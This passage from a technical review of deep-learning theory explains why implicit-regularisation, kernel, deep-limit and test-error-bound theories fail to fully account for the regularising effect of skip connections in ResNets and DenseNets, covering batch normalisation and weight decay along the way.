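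Shamir's theorem is hard to extend to several blocks because the representation need not improve at every block. In another example from Yun and colleagues, the error of the best linear fit rises from 0.32 on the inputs to 0.38 after the first block, then falls to 0 after the second. They proved that, under two conditions, every smooth point with zero gradient either matches the best linear predictor or has a direction in which the loss curves downwards, so training can escape. One condition always holds if the branch input widths, from the second block on, add up to less than the input dimension. With 3,072 inputs and 54 blocks, those widths can average at most 57.

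Without those conditions, they bounded how far the loss at such a point can exceed that of the best linear predictor. If each branch stretches differences between its inputs by a factor of at most r, the excess loss is at most proportional to (1 + r)ᴸ − 1. For r = 1/L this factor stays below 1.72 at any depth, but for r = 1 and 54 blocks it is about 10¹⁶.

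## Why has no theory captured the whole effect?

The bounds in the last section fail for ordinary ResNets mainly because they are too loose, but there are other obstacles. Some come from the skip connections, while others also affect plain networks, so a theory of skip connections has to overcome them too.

### Training and regularisation change together

To isolate a regularising effect, an experimenter would have to add a skip connection without changing how well the network trains. In the 2×2 example at the start, the residual model begins with a loss of 0.5 and the plain model with a loss of 2, so the skip connection helps training as well as changing the answer for the unseen input. Starting the plain model from the matrix with rows (1,0) and (0,0) removes this difference in training. The two models then have the same loss at every step, but their answers for the unseen input (0,1) still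 differ.

This works because the training loss depends only on the first column of the matrix, and the answer for (0,1) depends only on the second. In a deep network, the same weights determine both. To make deep plain networks train, researchers have had to change the starting weights, activation function, optimiser or training length, and each change can also alter which solution training reaches.

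Skip connections improve gradients and also keep the untrained network's function simple. Teney and colleagues measured this effect and note that most explanations of skip connections mention only their numerical benefits. Layer normalisation, which also helps deep networks train, had a similar side effect, because it removed the influence of weight size on complexity for every activation. Adding normalisation to make a plain network trainable therefore also changes which functions the network tends to start from.

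### Training may not minimise any single quantity

Under many theories of implicit regularisation, training reaches a solution that minimises some quantity, usually a norm. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives a problem in which training can make every norm grow without limit. The task is to fill in the missing entry a of a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, 1) and (1, 0). Gradient flow fits a plain linear network, which is a product of two or more matrices, to the three known entries.

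Any value of the unknown entry a fits the known entries exactly, and the determinant of the completed matrix is always a × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. Razin and Cohen proved that the determinant of the network's matrix never changes sign during training if the layers start out balanced (a condition that makes neighbouring layers equally large). If the determinant starts out positive, the network can therefore approach an exact fit but never reach one. Suppose the network has learned the two 1s, and its bottom-right entry is a small positive number ε instead of 0. The determinant is then aε − 1, which is positive only if a is larger than 1/ε, so a must be above 10 when ε is 0.1 and above 100 when ε is 0.01. As the loss falls to zero, a goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the matrix.

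The matrix also gets closer to rank 1 as a grows. The exact fit with a = 0 has singular values 1 and 1 and the smallest values of the usual norms. With a = 100, the singular values are about 100.01 and 0.01.

Random starting weights give a positive determinant half of the time, however small the weights are. A linear residual network with one-layer branches that start at zero begins as the identity matrix, so its determinant always starts at 1. Razin and Cohen proved that training a two-layer network from this start brings the loss to zero, so in that network the norms are certain to grow.

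The result does not depend on the known entry being exactly zero. If that entry is 0.01 and the determinant starts out positive, a must end up at 100 or more. But a = 0.01 fits the data just as well, with singular values of only 1.01 and 0.99.

Razin and Cohen suggested that training might minimise rank rather than a norm. In their experiments with tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a type of nonlinear network, gradient descent tended to find low-rank solutions. But this does not seem to hold for networks in general. According to Vardi, gradient flow on the squared loss does not favour low-rank weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks, at least on small datasets. Representation costs show which functions need only small weights, but training without weight decay may move towards a function that needs large ones, which limits what these costs can explain.

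### The optimiser's share is in dispute

An architecture could regularise without any help from the optimiser. If most weight settings that fit the training data also predict well on new data, the optimiser doesn't need to favour the ones that do. Researchers test this idea with "guess and check", which draws weights at random until the network fits its training set. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) found that on small training sets guess and check gave about the same test accuracy as SGD.

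Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced part of this result to the starting weights. For each method and choice of starting weights, they collected 2,000 small convolutional networks that classified 16 handwritten digits, all 0s or 7s, without error. When the weights started uniformly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiments, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With the smaller starting weights that are standard, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check did not improve. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every example correctly, the loss and its gradients are tiny and SGD effectively stops. Guess and check is unaffected because rescaling a layer does not change which class the network predicts.

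They also varied network size, this time including fully connected networks and a small ResNet. Extra width improved SGD but left guess and check almost unchanged, so they attributed the gain to the optimiser. Extra depth made guess and check worse and left SGD unchanged or worse, so they attributed the effect of depth to the architecture.

Depth hurt performance in these experiments, but it helped Kaiming He and colleagues' ResNets. Peleg and Hein expect depth to help when there is enough data, but guess and check is too slow to test this. A random two-class labelling matches 16 labels once in 65,536 tries and 50 labels about once in 10¹⁵, so the method is practical only for training sets far smaller than those on which ResNets do well.

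Theory does not settle the matter either. In 2025, theorists proved that in matrix factorisation, guess and check generalises worse as width grows and therefore does worse than gradient descent. They also proved that it generalises better as depth grows, whereas Peleg and Hein saw the opposite in image classifiers.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a guarantee for guess and check in plain ReLU networks of any depth. They assume that a small network, of width w and depth d, can explain the data. A larger network of width W and depth D then draws its weights uniformly from all the settings in a bounded range that fit the n training examples. With high probability, the chance that it gets a new example wrong is at most about

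wdWD/n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof uses the fact that a large network can compute the same function as the small one in a huge number of ways. These good settings take up much more volume than the settings that fit the training data but predict badly.

With w = 5, d = 3, W = 100 and D = 10, the guarantee is informative only with more than 15,000 examples, although the large network has over 90,000 weights. Wrong labels weaken it considerably. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound is about Wε, which equals 1 when the width is 100 and 1% of the labels are wrong.

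The theorem does not cover skip connections. A residual version might be stronger, because a branch with two weight matrices has almost no effect when its last matrix is close to zero, whatever the first one contains. A residual network might therefore have even more ways to compute a simple function.

Architecture also matters when a network is trained by gradient descent. Teney and colleagues built a network whose random weights produce all frequencies equally, so it has no preference for simple functions. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but they found the result practically useless. A skip connection could regularise by changing how many of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well, by changing which of those settings gradient descent reaches, or both. Theories of random weights address only the first effect, and theories of gradient flow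 address only the second.

### Exact descriptions exist only for tiny networks

A theory of residual networks also has to deal with the ReLUs inside the branches, which are hard to analyse even without skip connections. Vardi describes the case of a single neuron σ(w·x), trained with the squared loss until the loss is zero. If σ is strictly increasing, gradient flow ends at the weights closest to its starting point that fit the data, just as in linear regression. If σ is a ReLU, no useful function of w exists that training always minimises. Still, gradient flow from zero ends at weights at most twice as long as the shortest ones that fit.

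The effect is hard to analyse because a ReLU outputs zero for some examples, and those examples then contribute nothing to the gradient. Which examples influence the weights therefore depends on the whole course of training. If the examples are all perpendicular to one another, fitting one does not disturb the others, and earlier work proved that gradient flow then finds the solution with the smallest norm.

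In March 2026, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, extended this to random data that are only nearly perpendicular. (This is not the Lai who studied wide residual networks.) They gave a complete description for models with one or two ReLU neurons, in which only the neurons' input weights train. On such data, each neuron soon settles into being active on some examples and inactive on others. Gradient descent then ends close to the smallest-norm solution, but not exactly at it. If the input has d independent coordinates of variance 1, the distance between the two is proportional to

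√(n/d),

where n is the number of training examples. With 100 examples and a million coordinates, this is 0.01, ignoring constants.

The theorem requires the input dimension d to be at least a constant times n², where n is the number of training examples. A CIFAR photograph has 3,072 numbers, so even if its pixels were independent, the theorem would apply to at most 55 training images. Real pixels are strongly correlated, which lowers the limit further.

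A residual block has a second weight matrix that trains at the same time, and the block's inputs change as the earlier blocks learn. The 110-layer ResNet has 54 such blocks. Classification theory covers more, since its margin results apply to deep plain networks, but skip connections break the homogeneity those results rely on.

### Batch normalisation changes what weight decay does

Batch normalisation divides a layer's outputs by their standard deviation, so multiplying the layer's weights w by a positive number a has no effect on the network's output. The loss therefore depends only on the direction of the weights, ŵ = w/‖w‖. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, showed what this implies for weight decay. The argument takes three lines:

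J(aw) = J(w) for every a > 0

∇J(w) = ∇J(ŵ)/‖w‖

ŵₜ₊₁ ≈ ŵₜ − (η/‖wₜ‖²)·∇J(ŵₜ)

Differentiating the first line gives the second, and dividing an ordinary gradient step by ‖w‖ gives the third. The direction of the weights therefore changes as if the learning rate were η/‖w‖², which he calls the effective learning rate. With η = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 10, it is 0.001, and halving the length of the weights raises it to 0.004. Weight decay shortens the weights, which only makes the network learn faster and does not make the function simpler.

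The length of the weights also changes by itself. Moving along w does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras's theorem, each gradient step then makes w longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, calculated where the two effects balance. They assumed that every layer is normalised and that the noise from mini-batches is equal in all directions. The balance is at

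‖w‖⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ),

where σ² is the strength of the noise and d is the number of weights. Substituting this into η/‖w‖² shows that the effective learning rate is proportional to √(ηλ). Doubling the weight decay therefore changes it exactly as much as doubling the learning rate does.

Gradient flow doesn't capture the balance between gradient steps, which lengthen batch-normalised weights, and weight decay, which shrinks them. With infinitely small steps and no noise, nothing lengthens the weights, so weight decay shrinks them towards zero and the effective learning rate grows without limit. Theories based on gradient flow therefore can't describe practical training just by adding batch normalisation and weight decay.

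In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that weight decay raised the test accuracy of a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 73.61% to 77.73%. Without weight decay, the growth of the weights cut the effective learning rate tenfold over the first 50 epochs. The team then trained a network without weight decay but rescaled its weights after every epoch to give each layer the same norm as in the network with weight decay. This closed almost the entire accuracy gap, even though rescaling does not change the network's predictions. Applying weight decay only to the last layer, which has no batch normalisation, made little difference.

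So weight decay in this ResNet works mostly by raising the effective learning rate. Zhang and colleagues think this regularises the network by increasing the noise in training. Theories of representation cost instead assume that weight decay penalises functions that need large weights, but a normalised layer can compute any of its functions with arbitrarily small weights.

Weight decay still acts in the ordinary way on layers without normalisation, so a single setting can have different effects in different parts of a network. In the experiments in *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), weight decay shrank two normalised layers much faster than the unnormalised output layer.

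Skip connections complicate the analysis further because they change how weight decay affects a normalisation layer's learned scale. In a plain ReLU network, each normalisation cancels the learned scale of the one before it, and van Laarhoven found in preliminary experiments that applying weight decay to these scales made no difference. In a ResNet, the branch's output joins the skip path before the next normalisation, so the learned scale can determine how large the branch is relative to the skip path. Weight decay on this scale can therefore pull a block towards copying its input, which constrains the function the network computes. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) reports that weight decay on the learned scales and shifts helps only in architectures with ResNet-like connections, and only on tasks where the model already overfits.

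### The state of a dense block grows

Most theories of residual networks follow a hidden state of fixed size from block to block. In the dense block described at the start, with 16 starting channels and a growth rate of 12, the state grows to 160 channels after twelve layers. The weight matrices of successive layers have different shapes, so we can't take the differences between them that the neural ODE results rely on. A differential equation also needs a state of constant dimension.

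Padding the state with zeros solves part of the problem. Suppose the state has all 160 channels from the start, 144 of them zero, and each layer writes its output into 12 unused channels. In the small example with x₀ = (1,2) and x₁ = (3,0), the padded state is (1,2,0,0) and the first layer adds (0,0,3,0). A dense block is then a residual network whose branches write only to unused channels, and it copies its input if all its weights are zero. Arguments that rely only on this copying might therefore carry over from residual networks.

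Arguments that need each block to change the state only slightly do not apply to DenseNets. In the padded block, each new channel goes from zero to its final value in a single layer and then stays fixed. In the example, the first layer adds a vector of length 3 to a state of length 2.2. Multiplying each layer's output by 1/L would not fix this, because every DenseNet layer starts with batch normalisation, which cancels the factor. Letting the depth go to infinity also makes the state infinitely wide, since each layer adds its own channels.

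Padding also works only within one block, because the transition layers between blocks have no skip path around them.

### What each theory keeps

The table shows which of seven features of practical networks the main theories include. "Partly" means that only some results of that kind include the feature, or that they do so under strong restrictions.

- **Kernel theory.** The results for finite width and for DenseNets mostly describe networks before training.
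- **Small weights.** The formulas are exact for linear networks, but for ReLU networks they give only upper and lower limits. The results for residual networks mostly assume infinite depth.
- **Late-training margin.** Kunin and colleagues include normalisation layers. Cai and colleagues include DenseNets without batch normalisation, but they identify the limiting solution only for smooth networks.
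- **Deep limit.** Most of the proofs need smooth activations, and they describe a finite network only up to an error that shrinks with depth.
- **Bounds on test error.** Allen-Zhu and Li analyse stochastic gradient descent. The theorem of Cortes and colleagues covers dense connections into the output unit.

| Feature | Kernel | Small weights | Late-training margin | Deep limit | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
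| Nonlinearity | yes | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| Batch normalisation | no | no | partly | no | no |
| Finite width | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Finite depth | yes | partly | yes | partly | yes |
| Feature learning | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mini-batch noise | no | no | no | no | partly |
| DenseNets | partly | no | partly | no | partly |
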